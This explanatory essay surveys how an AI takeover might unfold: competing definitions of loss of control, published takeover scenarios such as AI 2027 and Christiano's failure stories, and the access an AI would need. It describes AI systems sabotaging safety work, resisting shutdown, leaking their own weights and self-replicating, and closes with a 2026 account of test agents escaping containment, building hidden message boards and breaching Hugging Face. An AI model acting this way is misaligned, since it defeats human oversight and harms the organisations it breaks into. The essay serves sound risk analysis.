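# How an AI takeover might unfold: what is uncertain, and why it matters for judging the risk

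## What is an AI takeover, and what is uncertain about its path?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with goals that people would not endorse make the most consequential decisions about the future. According to Veiga's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and less than ten years later the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them. California's Senate Bill 53 now counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models must identify and report, according to a study by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) for Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

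The path of an AI takeover, meaning the steps by which control would pass from people to AI systems, is unsettled. Researchers who take the danger seriously disagree about where the AI would run, how much hardware it would have, how it would affect the physical world and what people would do in the meantime.

### The basic terms

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. The weights are stored as files, so anyone who has them and enough compute (the processing power used to train and run models) can run copies of the model. An agent is a model that someone has set up to carry out many steps on its own with tools such as a web browser or a command line. For example, an agent with the account details could rent a server, while a chatbot would only explain how to rent one.

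Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It need not involve anything like malice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes two ordinary ways it arises. First, developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

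Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can be brief and local. If a copy of a model were running on a rented server that nobody could find, its developer would have lost control of it, but people would still control every parliament, army and power station. A takeover is the most extreme form of loss of control.

Neither term means extinction. After a takeover, people might live on, perhaps comfortably, with no say in anything important. AI could also cause extinction without a takeover, for instance if a terrorist used a model to design a pathogen. When a general or a company uses obedient AI systems to seize a country, that is a human coup, because the people giving the orders remain in charge. Cases where somebody deliberately builds or instructs a system to undermine human control are harder to classify. The *International AI Safety Report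 2026* treats this as a real possibility, with motives that range from malice to ethical objections to restricting AI. If the system then stops obeying its sponsor, the outcome counts as a takeover, whoever began it. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence with no seizure of power, is another borderline case.

### Competing definitions of loss of control

Officials use the phrase "loss of control" for different things. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how developers of general-purpose AI can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It defines the phrase, in a passage Stix and colleagues quote, as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", so a temporary loss would count. The summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase only for systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear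 path to regaining control".

The two definitions differ widely. Stix and colleagues compared the European wording with the "no clear path" phrase, which also appeared in the previous edition of the safety report. They applied both to a real case in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. People had failed to direct the agent reliably, so a literal reader of the European text could call this a loss of control. Under the "no clear path" definition it was not one, because regaining control was simple. The researchers also pointed out that "no clear path" doesn't settle whether control is lost when recovery is possible but extremely costly. The 2026 edition's chapter on the subject includes cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", so its definition is somewhat wider than the one in the edition's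 summary.

The newest official definition moves back towards the European one. It comes from *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established. Under the panel's definition, people have lost control once they can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own, even if the loss can be reversed. Between May and July 2026, according to the panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, agents under test at OpenAI got past network restrictions and compromised parts of another company's systems before people stopped them. That was arguably a temporary loss of control under the panel's definition, but not under the safety report's. Whether control "has already been lost" therefore depends on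 which definition the speaker is using.

### Three degrees

Stix and colleagues prefer to grade losses of control by severity and persistence rather than argue over a single threshold. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by preventing the AI system from doing more damage and by stopping any processes it has already started.

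Deviation, the lowest level on their scale, causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Examples are the deleted database and a purchase made by OpenAI's agent Operator when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. The example is "CyberChain Reaction", a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux of the research organisation RAND, in which an AI locks administrators out of critical systems and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People pull the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and the standard example is human extinction.

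The grading rests on a search through 130 works, which yielded 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 were concrete enough to put a price on. Stix and colleagues used economic damage as a proxy for both axes and converted it to a scale from 0 to 100:

position = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A score of 100 thus stands for $550 trillion. The border between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, or about 62 on the scale. This is the inflation-adjusted value of a $1 billion threshold from a 2011 risk assessment led by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached that amount. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios causes about $30 billion in losses. Eight scenarios fall in the bounded range and four end in extinction. Stix and colleagues infer from this that researchers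 do not have today's mishaps in mind when they write about loss of control.

This vocabulary is useful, but the chart behind it is weaker than it looks because each scenario gets the same dollar figure on both axes. That may be adequate for the 12 cases plotted, as Stix and colleagues believe, but it can't represent an event that is severe and short, or mild and permanent. They also excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain for their method, which is a serious omission for the study of takeover. If everyone survived but humans no longer decided anything, the loss would be about as persistent as one can imagine, yet its cost in dollars might be small, or even negative if the machines ran the economy well.

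### Whether, when and how

Whether, when and how an AI takeover would happen are separate questions, and public warnings seldom answer all three. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, cautioned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards. His warning was about when AI might gain this ability, and did not address whether any system would use it or whether control of the internet would bring control of anything else. Veiga also reports, from the same week, that Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10%. This estimate does not specify how it would happen. The 12 scenarios from the Apollo study describe in some detail how a takeover might happen, but include no estimate of likelihood.

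A detailed account of how an AI takeover could happen doesn't show that one is likely, because each added step could fail. Someone can also be confident that a takeover will happen without knowing how, if many paths lead to one. And a takeover might not happen when AI systems become capable of it, because those systems might be well aligned or well confined.

Still, the questions depend on one another, so even someone who only wants to know when a takeover might happen has reason to consider how it would happen. If a takeover requires factories that AI systems can run without people, it cannot happen before those factories exist, but it could happen much sooner if a network connection is enough.

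### Four uncertainties about the path

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three factors that would have to be present for a takeover: capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, gives nearly the same list and says that all three came together in the summer of 2026 "in a real system, not a laboratory". Much of the dispute about the path concerns the world around the AI system rather than its capabilities or propensity, and most of that dispute is about four unknowns.

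Access means the systems, accounts, tools and authority that an AI can use, whether people granted them or the AI took them. An AI with permission to manage cloud servers could copy itself early and unnoticed, while one that can only answer customers' questions would first have to break out of its restrictions, which takes time and may leave traces.

Compute limits how many copies of a model can run and how fast they can work. If only a few large data centres have enough compute to run many copies quickly, a takeover would more likely begin inside them or proceed slowly.

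Physical leverage is the ability to cause effects in the material world, through machines, infrastructure, weapons or people. If AI systems needed their own robots and power supply before they could do without human labour, a takeover would come later, and the systems would depend for a long time on the people they were displacing.

Institutional response covers what companies, governments, armies and international bodies do when they detect, or fail to detect, a loss of control. The speed of a shutdown could determine whether an attempted takeover stays a small incident or grows. The response depends heavily on detection, and Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

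The four ingredients are not independent. An AI system that already runs a firm's servers with permission doesn't need to steal compute, and one whose advice people follow can get them to do physical tasks for it. An argument that an AI couldn't obtain one ingredient may therefore rule out one path to takeover but leave similar paths open.

### Why the risk is "unusually ambiguous"

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* tells policymakers to prepare for loss of control over AI, a risk whose likelihood, nature and timing are "unusually ambiguous". One reason is that specialists disagree. Some consider human extinction a plausible result of losing control. Others think catastrophe is implausible, either because AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. These views rest on different expectations about what future systems will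 be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Specialists also disagree about which combination of abilities would be enough for a loss of control.

The evidence that might narrow these differences is incomplete. The same experts find a lack of detailed threat modelling, which traces how a given harm could come about. They cannot say at what level a capability becomes dangerous, or how several capabilities would combine. Test results have also become harder to trust, because models now regularly recognise when they are being tested and find loopholes in the scoring.

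Part of this assessment is dated. Its judgement that agents could not yet operate alone for as long as a loss of control would require rests on evidence from before December 2025. The assessment also notes that the length of task agents can manage had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. At that pace, it more than triples in a year. The incidents of summer 2026 came after the assessment. In September 2026, Veiga still found no widely accepted estimate of timing and no consensus on likelihood. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI declined to estimate either, but it did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

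### Why there is no base rate

For most hazards, such as floods and air crashes, an analyst would start from a base rate, the frequency of the event in comparable past cases. No AI takeover has ever occurred, but that is weak evidence about the future because almost all AI systems so far could not have carried one out.

The Loss of Control Observatory collects reports of smaller incidents, in which AI systems escape users' control, lie or ignore instructions. It recorded more than 300 in July 2026, almost double the number for June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026). The number of reports can rise simply because more people are using agents or because the press is paying attention. Even a perfect count of small failures would not be enough to estimate the frequency of takeovers, because that also depends on what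 share of small failures grow into large ones, and none has yet done so.

Older industries offer limited guidance on AI takeover. Stix and colleagues looked for a usable definition of "loss of control" in aviation, nuclear power, defence and other fields, and found the term applied to everything from an aircraft leaving its flight path to the chain reaction at Chernobyl. None of those fields has had to deal with a system that might itself drive the loss and work against attempts to regain control. Engineers estimate the chance of disasters that have never happened by working out a sequence of failures that would lead to them and estimating the chance of each failure. Researchers have not yet agreed on the sequence for an AI takeover.

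## What paths have been described, and where do they differ?

Researchers have described many ways an AI takeover might unfold, in anything from a paragraph to a month-by-month story. Six are especially prominent. In two, the takeover begins with very capable AI inside a single project and spreads outwards. In the other four, AI systems already do much of the world's work before people lose control, and in most of these the loss of control is hard to date precisely.

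### Takeovers that begin in one place

The oldest path is best known from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), though Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full time on the dangers of advanced AI, had set out much of it by 2008. In a world much like the present one, a single AI system becomes good at AI research and starts to improve itself. Each improvement helps it find the next, so its abilities pass those of every human expert within months, or perhaps days. It behaves well while people can still switch it off. It reaches the internet because its owners connect it, or because it hacks its way out or persuades someone to release it, and it quietly gathers money and hardware. Once nobody can stop it, it acts openly. Yudkowsky illustrated the last stage with an AI that designs proteins, emails the DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and uses payment or deception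 to get somebody to mix the vials that come back. The mixture assembles into a first, primitive machine that can build better ones.

This path requires very little of the surrounding world. The system starts with almost no access and needs no more compute than its developer already owns, because it learns to use the same hardware better. It has no factories, so it invents its own means of acting on the physical world. Companies and governments hardly matter, because events move too fast for them to respond. The path therefore depends entirely on the jump in ability. If each improvement needed new chips or slow experiments, rivals and regulators would have time to catch up.

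*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, also involves self-improvement, but adds a company, a government and a foreign rival. A fictional American firm, OpenBrain, trains AI mainly to speed up AI research. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each a better researcher than any human and about 50 times as fast. Training rewarded success at tasks far more than honesty, and Agent-4 ends up with drives to continue its research and gain influence. It doesn't try to escape, because it expects to design its own successor. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging safety work, and a whistleblower tells the press. A joint committee of company and government officials then has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor two months behind.

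In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins over officials mostly by giving excellent advice. It persuades the American military that China is developing terrifying weapons, while a Chinese AI tells Chinese officials the same about the United States. Both governments open special economic zones, where AIs direct human workers to build factories that produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The two countries' AI systems then make a deal, and in 2030 a biological weapon kills nearly everyone. In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains more transparent models, and people stay in charge.

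In AI 2027, people give the AI almost all of its access. The company OpenBrain controls a fifth of the world's AI compute by August 2027, and human builders give the AI its first physical power. Officials see the danger but continue because they fear China. The two endings diverge at the committee's vote, but both depend mainly on an earlier step, in which automated research takes OpenBrain from an AI that can replace its best programmers in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. AI 2027 says progress that year could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than it depicts. At the slow end, a committee would have years to examine the evidence.

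The year in the title was their single most likely date when they published, but their median estimates were later, and they have since revised them. In April 2026, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, put real progress at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. The three were pleased with the section on coding automation in early 2026 but less pleased with the section on mid-2026, because China had apparently not merged its AI companies into a national project, and security at the leading American companies fell short of the level in the story. These checks cover only the opening chapters. The forecasters had called the part up to the end of 2026 much better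 grounded than the rest, and the steps in which AI systems take power all come after that.

A few changed assumptions can lead to a different path. Steven Veld's variant for AI Futures Project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), keeps the dates but changes two main assumptions: OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Agent-4, which helps run the company's security, lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and allies itself with the Chinese model. After the US President orders it switched off, it posts its weights on public websites and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American dominance. Its compute would then come from willing states, so no single committee could stop it with a vote.

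### Takeovers that spread through the economy

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, doubted that a powerful AI would take its creators by surprise unless progress was very fast. His *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two slower failures. The first arises because trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to raise someone's stated satisfaction than to help them live well. People would put AI systems trained on such measures in charge of companies, investments, policing and lawmaking, and for a while the results would look good. When the systems cheated, people would notice and improve the measures. Eventually these fixes would become too complicated for people to work out and would themselves require AI that pursued something measurable. People would be getting richer,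 and Christiano expected no point at which thoughtful observers all agreed that something had gone wrong.

In the second failure, some AI systems come to seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and performing well is a good way to gain influence, so these systems score as highly as ones that simply do their jobs. They stay useful and look harmless for as long as that helps them gain influence. Occasionally an automated company takes the money and disappears, and people fix the fault. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack sets off failures that spread from one automated system to the next. Once people could no longer recover from the collapse, the influence-seeking systems would have no reason to keep cooperating. Christiano also allowed for a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order and nothing happens.

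Both failures assume that people give AI systems access in return for good service. The systems run on hardware their owners pay for, and their physical power comes from the automated factories, police forces and armies that society has built around them. In both, institutions respond to small problems, often successfully. The first failure depends mostly on the claim that repairs stop working as the systems grow more complex, and the second on how often training produces influence-seekers. Christiano wrote that he did not know how often it would, but he found it very plausible that influence-seekers would appear by default.

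Andrew Critch told a story in which no AI system needs to seek power for itself. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated firms, in materials, construction, property and utilities, trade more and more with one another. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a "production web" that can run without input from anyone else. The web sells people plenty of cheap goods, which makes harm hard to prove in court, and board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or placating it. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, their facilities are too well defended to close, and people depend on them too much for basic needs. The web gradually uses up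 farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch told this story three times with different details. In the second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the third, banks automate to keep pace and governments demand regular reports, but countries with lax rules attract the business, and strict ones have to follow or decline. All three versions end the same way because competition favours whoever automates next. The firms buy their access, compute and machinery through ordinary trade, so the story depends on competitive pressure staying strong for years while signs of trouble accumulate. Critch inferred that shutting down or correcting one company or one AI system might not be enough to prevent the outcome.

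*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes people losing power gradually, without sudden advances or hostile AI. Economies and states serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over the work, firms and governments need people less, and people lose bargaining power. The losses also reinforce one another, since whoever holds economic power can shape culture and law. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the economic part as a sequence in which capable AI leads to widespread use, which displaces workers, who then cannot afford to live.

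A state could break that chain by taxing automated firms and supporting everyone else. People would then depend on a state that had no practical need of them, and the crucial question is whether it would keep supporting them. Existing welfare states support many people who have no paid work, but those people live among voters and taxpayers the state still relies on. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) highlights another assumption the gradual accounts share, that AI progress continues without interruption while people are displaced. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress by provoking a political revolt or shrinking the markets that pay for new models.

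The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe, typically caused by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds through smaller disruptions that weaken society until an event it could once have withstood causes a collapse. Christiano's cascade closely fits the description of an accumulative risk. His slow drift and the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe fit it less well, because neither needs a triggering event.

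The table sets out what each path assumes.

| Path | Access | Compute | Physical leverage | Institutional response | Step that carries most weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One self-improving system | Almost none at first, then escape, persuasion or release | The developer's own | New technology, late in the story | Too slow to matter | A sudden jump in ability |
| *AI 2027* | People grant it: research, security, later the military | A fifth of the world's AI compute | Factories and robots that people build under AI direction | Officials see the danger and continue because of a rival | Automated research reaches superintelligence within a year |
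| Drift towards measurable goals | People grant it across society | Owners pay for it | Automated companies and public services | Many repairs, which eventually fail | Complexity outgrows people's ability to make repairs |
| Cascade of influence-seeking systems | People grant it across society | Owners pay for it | Automated industry, police and armies | Patches for small failures, no recovery from a large one | Training produces influence-seekers that tests miss |
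| Production web | Companies grant it to stay competitive | Companies buy it | The web's own factories, robots and utilities | Regulators fall behind, and strict countries lose business | Competition stays strong despite visible harm |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | People grant it in the economy, culture and the state | Spread through the economy | Existing institutions, as they automate | Institutions drift away from human interests | Institutions stop serving people they no longer need |

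In every row but the first, people voluntarily give the AI most of its access. Measures against escape, such as isolating a model from the internet, would help most against the self-improving system and Veld's version of Agent-4, but would do little against an AI to which people have already given access.

### Speed, number and goals

In 2021 Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven prominent takeover stories and found that three variables were enough to tell them apart. The first is whether AI capabilities jump within a very short period or grow step by step. The second is whether one system takes over or many do. The third is which goals the systems have and, if the goals are bad, how they became bad.

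A takeover can be fast or slow and can involve one AI system or many, and all four combinations have been described. Bostrom describes a fast takeover by one system. In Critch's "flash economy", which is also fast, several systems become superintelligent within months and agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into sectors. The failures Christiano describes and the production web are slow and involve many systems. For a slow takeover by one system, Clarke and Martin used a story by Kokotajlo, in which one AI among many buys more hardware, invests in its own improvement and pulls ahead of the others.

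Clarke and Martin distinguished outer misalignment, where developers reward a poor stand-in for what they want, from inner misalignment, where the system learns some other goal in training, such as avoiding shutdown. They suspected that the difference would hardly matter in practice for a single superintelligent system, since in either case it would try to gain power and be able to do so.

In the slow stories, the training target affects how soon people lose control. Clarke and Martin compare the target to a window, made up of human feedback and statistics, through which the AI sees the world and tries to make it look good. When the feedback and statistics are broad and detailed, as in Christiano's drift, they are difficult to fake. Life stays pleasant for a long time, and Clarke and Martin put the chance that the machines would leave some people alone at perhaps 50%. The production web has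 a much cruder target, output, so people lose control sooner. Systems that only seek influence can act even earlier, because they don't need to keep up appearances once they can prevent people from taking back control.

The two scenarios from 2025 appeared after this scheme. *AI 2027* fits it reasonably well as a fast takeover in which one system, later working with a foreign one, pursues goals that arose in training. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slow process involving many systems, but the scheme's question about goals barely applies to it. People in general could lose their influence even if each AI did what its owner asked, so a classification based on the goals of AI systems misses the main cause.

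### What the stories have to assume

Martin, with Clarke's help, wrote a second post on the less visible assumptions behind these stories. Its main finding is a trade-off. A fast takeover requires an AI capable enough to win from a very weak starting position. A slow one can involve less capable systems, since people have already given them money, factories and authority, but there has to be a reason why people would keep deploying dangerous systems for years, possibly despite a series of accidents.

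Martin's explanation was competitive pressure. Advanced AI would bring profits and military advantage, those who profit would have the means to weaken regulation, and the danger might be hard to see. It is uncertain whether such pressure would survive repeated accidents, and he compared two historical analogies. Governments never came to treat nuclear weapons as ordinary weapons of war, which suggests that people can hold back from something catastrophic. But scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the subject reached high levels of government in the late 1960s, and emissions continued. The nuclear analogy fits better if harm from AI follows quickly and hits those responsible, while the climate analogy fits better if the profits come first and the harm falls on everybody.

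The second post also considers how well short-term fixes work on misaligned AI, a property Martin called "hackability". Intermediate hackability is the most dangerous. If fixes always work, there is no disaster, and if they never work, repeated early accidents may frighten people into stopping. But if fixes work on weaker systems and fail on stronger ones, each success builds confidence, and people hand over more power until they meet a failure they cannot repair. Martin thought current methods were heading for this middle case, at least for outer misalignment. Fast takeover stories need no assumption about hackability because they leave no time for fixes.

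Martin was less sure how capable an AI would have to be. Economic reasoning suggests that anyone trying to take over the world needs a substantial share of its resources, because everyone else will resist. But in 1920 Hitler held a tiny share of the world's wealth, and twenty years later he controlled a significant fraction of its resources. The post offers one usable test of plausibility, which is to count the human decisions that must all go wrong. Christiano's drift scenario requires few identifiable mistakes beyond a general failure to restrict automation, while his cascade scenario requires people to keep deploying AI through an escalating series of disasters.

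Martin produced four more stories by changing these settings. In one, AI systems serve their own countries loyally but misjudge one another, and commit themselves to wars that their operators cannot call off. The familiar paths are unlikely to be a complete list, since a few changes were enough to produce four new ones.

### Which paths researchers expect

In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent a survey on this question to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss, and divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category.

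On average, respondents gave 16% to the single superintelligent system, 16% to Christiano's influence-seekers and 18% to his drift towards measurable goals. They gave 26% to war made worse by AI and deliberate misuse of AI together, and the remaining 25% to "other" (the figures are rounded). The three standard takeover stories covered only about half of the probability. Their true share is probably somewhat larger, because at least a few respondents who chose "other" described variations on those stories. Most of the other scenarios they mentioned had no public write-up.

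Respondents' estimates varied widely around the averages. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options. The middle half of estimates for the single superintelligent system ranged from 5% to 20%. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median certainty of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Since entering the field, 69% had lowered their estimate for the single-system scenario, though Carlier and colleagues noted that these respondents might have come to expect another catastrophe to happen first.

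These figures don't show how likely a catastrophe is, since respondents had to assume one. The lack of agreement among respondents is a more reliable finding than any of the percentages. The figures come from people who had chosen to work on the problem, and they predate the production web, *AI 2027* and today's AI agents. Carlier and colleagues also said they would do many things differently in a second survey.

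Nobody appears to have repeated the survey. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) still noted a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible, and found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. A bigger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), collected ratings of 24 risks from 272 experts in late 2025. The experts gave five of the risks, including dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power, a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes even with pragmatic mitigations in place. These ratings cannot show how experts would divide the risk of takeover among paths, because all 24 risks were rated more than 5% likely to cause catastrophe, which would add up to over 100% if each were a separate route to the same event.

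### The uses and dangers of a detailed story

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* in detail because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and compared their work to the American military's war games over Taiwan, which are useful even though no war would follow the script. Writing out every step forced them to answer questions that a summary can skip, such as who would guard the company's servers or what officials would do with ambiguous evidence. It also produced predictions specific enough for others to check, which is why the August 2026 update could list particular misses.

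A vivid story can also reach powerful people, so it matters whether they find it convincing for good reasons. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, and that its creators followed it in July 2026 with a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040.

Detail is often a bad reason to think a path likely. Two events can't be more likely together than either is alone, so adding a step to a story can lower its probability but never raise it. A path with six steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Yet readers tend to find a story more likely when it has more detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely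 a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations was. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, although its question described only one of the ways relations could break down. The invasion gave a cause for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

Christiano made the same point about his own subject: "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." He did not find this reassuring, because he thought many different visions could follow from the same underlying problem. Similarly, refuting one of Critch's three versions of the production web hardly weakens the other two. A flaw in one story clearly counts less against a whole family of stories than against that story, though whether an outcome can be foreseen when none of its particular paths can is a separate dispute.

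People also make the reverse mistake of giving too little weight to paths nobody has written down. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. When they removed several major causes from the diagram, people raised their estimate for "all other problems" by far less than they should have, and experienced mechanics did little better. If specialists in AI risk think the same way, the 25% they gave to "other" scenarios in 2020 may have been too low.

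## What access would an AI need, and what do the incidents of 2026 show?

How much access an AI would need depends largely on where it starts. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 works inside the company that built it. In Veld's variant, it ends up on public websites, while Critch's production web operates with authority that companies give it. The starting position affects what the AI can easily do and who is likely to notice.

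### Three starting positions

An AI that runs on its developer's own computers has the hardware it needs, its weights are close by, and many copies of it may be working at once. If it does research, it may be able to influence how the developer trains the AI's successor without breaking into any systems. Avoiding observation is harder, because the developer can record every action, stop any run, and often read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. But outsiders see almost nothing of a company's internal work, so if the staff don't monitor the AI, probably nobody will.

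An AI can run as a copy elsewhere only if someone releases or steals its weights, or if it gets them out itself. It also needs machines to run on. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, had models break into remote machines and set up the software for running a model there. The models' success rate rose from 5% to 81% in twelve months, according to Awesome Agents Weekly's *AI builds its first zero-day, agents self-replicate, o3 lands*. A commercial model would still have to get its own weights out of its developer's storage, where security is presumably tighter than on most machines. If it did, the developer could not log the copy's activity or shut it down. Detection would fall to cloud companies, the owners of hijacked machines and the police, and each might see only a fragment that looked like ordinary crime.

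An AI that people have given authority can place orders, move money or change settings through its own accounts, without breaking in. Its role limits what it can do, and its employer can withdraw that role, although this gets harder once the business depends on the AI. The employer's staff and customers are the most likely to notice a problem, but harmful actions may look just like the AI's normal work.

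An AI could also move from one position to another, as Agent-4 does when its weights leave the company.

### Apollo's framework, applied to a power grid

Given the disagreement over which abilities are dangerous, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research focus on an AI's surroundings, which people can change now. They divide these into deployment context, affordances and permissions.

Deployment context is the combination of a use case and an environment. Suppose a power company uses an AI agent in its control room. If the agent only summarises old maintenance records, the environment is critical but the use case isn't, and a mistake does little harm. If it balances supply and demand across a region, a mistake could black out cities, and one failure could set off the next before anyone could step in. Stix and colleagues would call this second context "high-stakes".

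Affordances are the resources and opportunities for action that the agent's environment offers. Here they might be live readings from substations, a connection to the switches that route power, an email account and a tool for running code. Permissions are the uses of these that people have authorised. The company might let the agent read every sensor but require an engineer's approval before it opens a switch. An agent with permission to open a switch still needs a connection to it, and if it has the connection but not the permission, safety depends on the software enforcing the rule.

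Stix and colleagues advise companies to check whether the task needs each affordance, to think through everything it would enable, and to grant the fewest permissions the task requires. The balancing agent probably doesn't need email. It also shouldn't be able to create cloud accounts or manage passwords, because it could use those abilities to extend its own privileges. Stix and colleagues also warn that a more advanced system might persuade a poorly informed engineer to grant it more permissions.

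They doubt that such restraint will last, because wider access makes an agent more useful and competitors will offer it. After a winter without problems, the power company might drop the approval step for routine switching. A neighbouring utility might then connect its own agent to save money. The agent could now cause a blackout that engineers would struggle to reverse, even though nothing had yet gone wrong. Stix and colleagues call this a "state of vulnerability", in which a sufficiently capable AI has enough access and ability to cause a loss of control, or could get them by itself, and only a trigger is missing. People create this state through their own choices in the grid example, but an agent could also create it by finding a flaw in the control software that gives it the same access.

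The trigger is either misalignment or "pure malfunction", an error that doesn't stem from a wrong goal. Stix and colleagues conclude that "every deployment is a roll of the dice" in a state of vulnerability, because nobody can rule out malfunctions in advance.

That leaves open how likely a serious failure is. If the chance is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 50 years this is about 40% if p is 1%, but only 0.5% if p is 0.01%. The likely consequences also depend on whether the trigger is malfunction or misalignment. A malfunctioning agent might black out a region, but it would have no reason to stop engineers from restoring the power. A takeover requires something that works against recovery, so misalignment matters far more than malfunction for the risk of takeover.

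Much also depends on whether an AI could get this access by itself. If AI systems can use only what people give them, careful companies can stay out of the state of vulnerability. Three disclosures from the summer of 2026 bear on this question.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment were taking a hacking test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Most of the activity came from copies of an unreleased research model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had meant them to work separately and without internet access.

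The agents could, however, reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages. On 12 May, during an earlier training run, an agent left a note there to ask whether others had found a missing file. Agents then used the service as a message board and found flaws in it that let them reach the internet. By 4 July their traffic had crashed it. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the message board. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another message board.

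Agents that were stuck on their tasks then started looking for solutions in other companies' systems. On 10 July, one of them found login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Users had left the credentials exposed online, and the agent shared them with the others. The agents used the credentials and several previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology. The agents also turned back to OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters.

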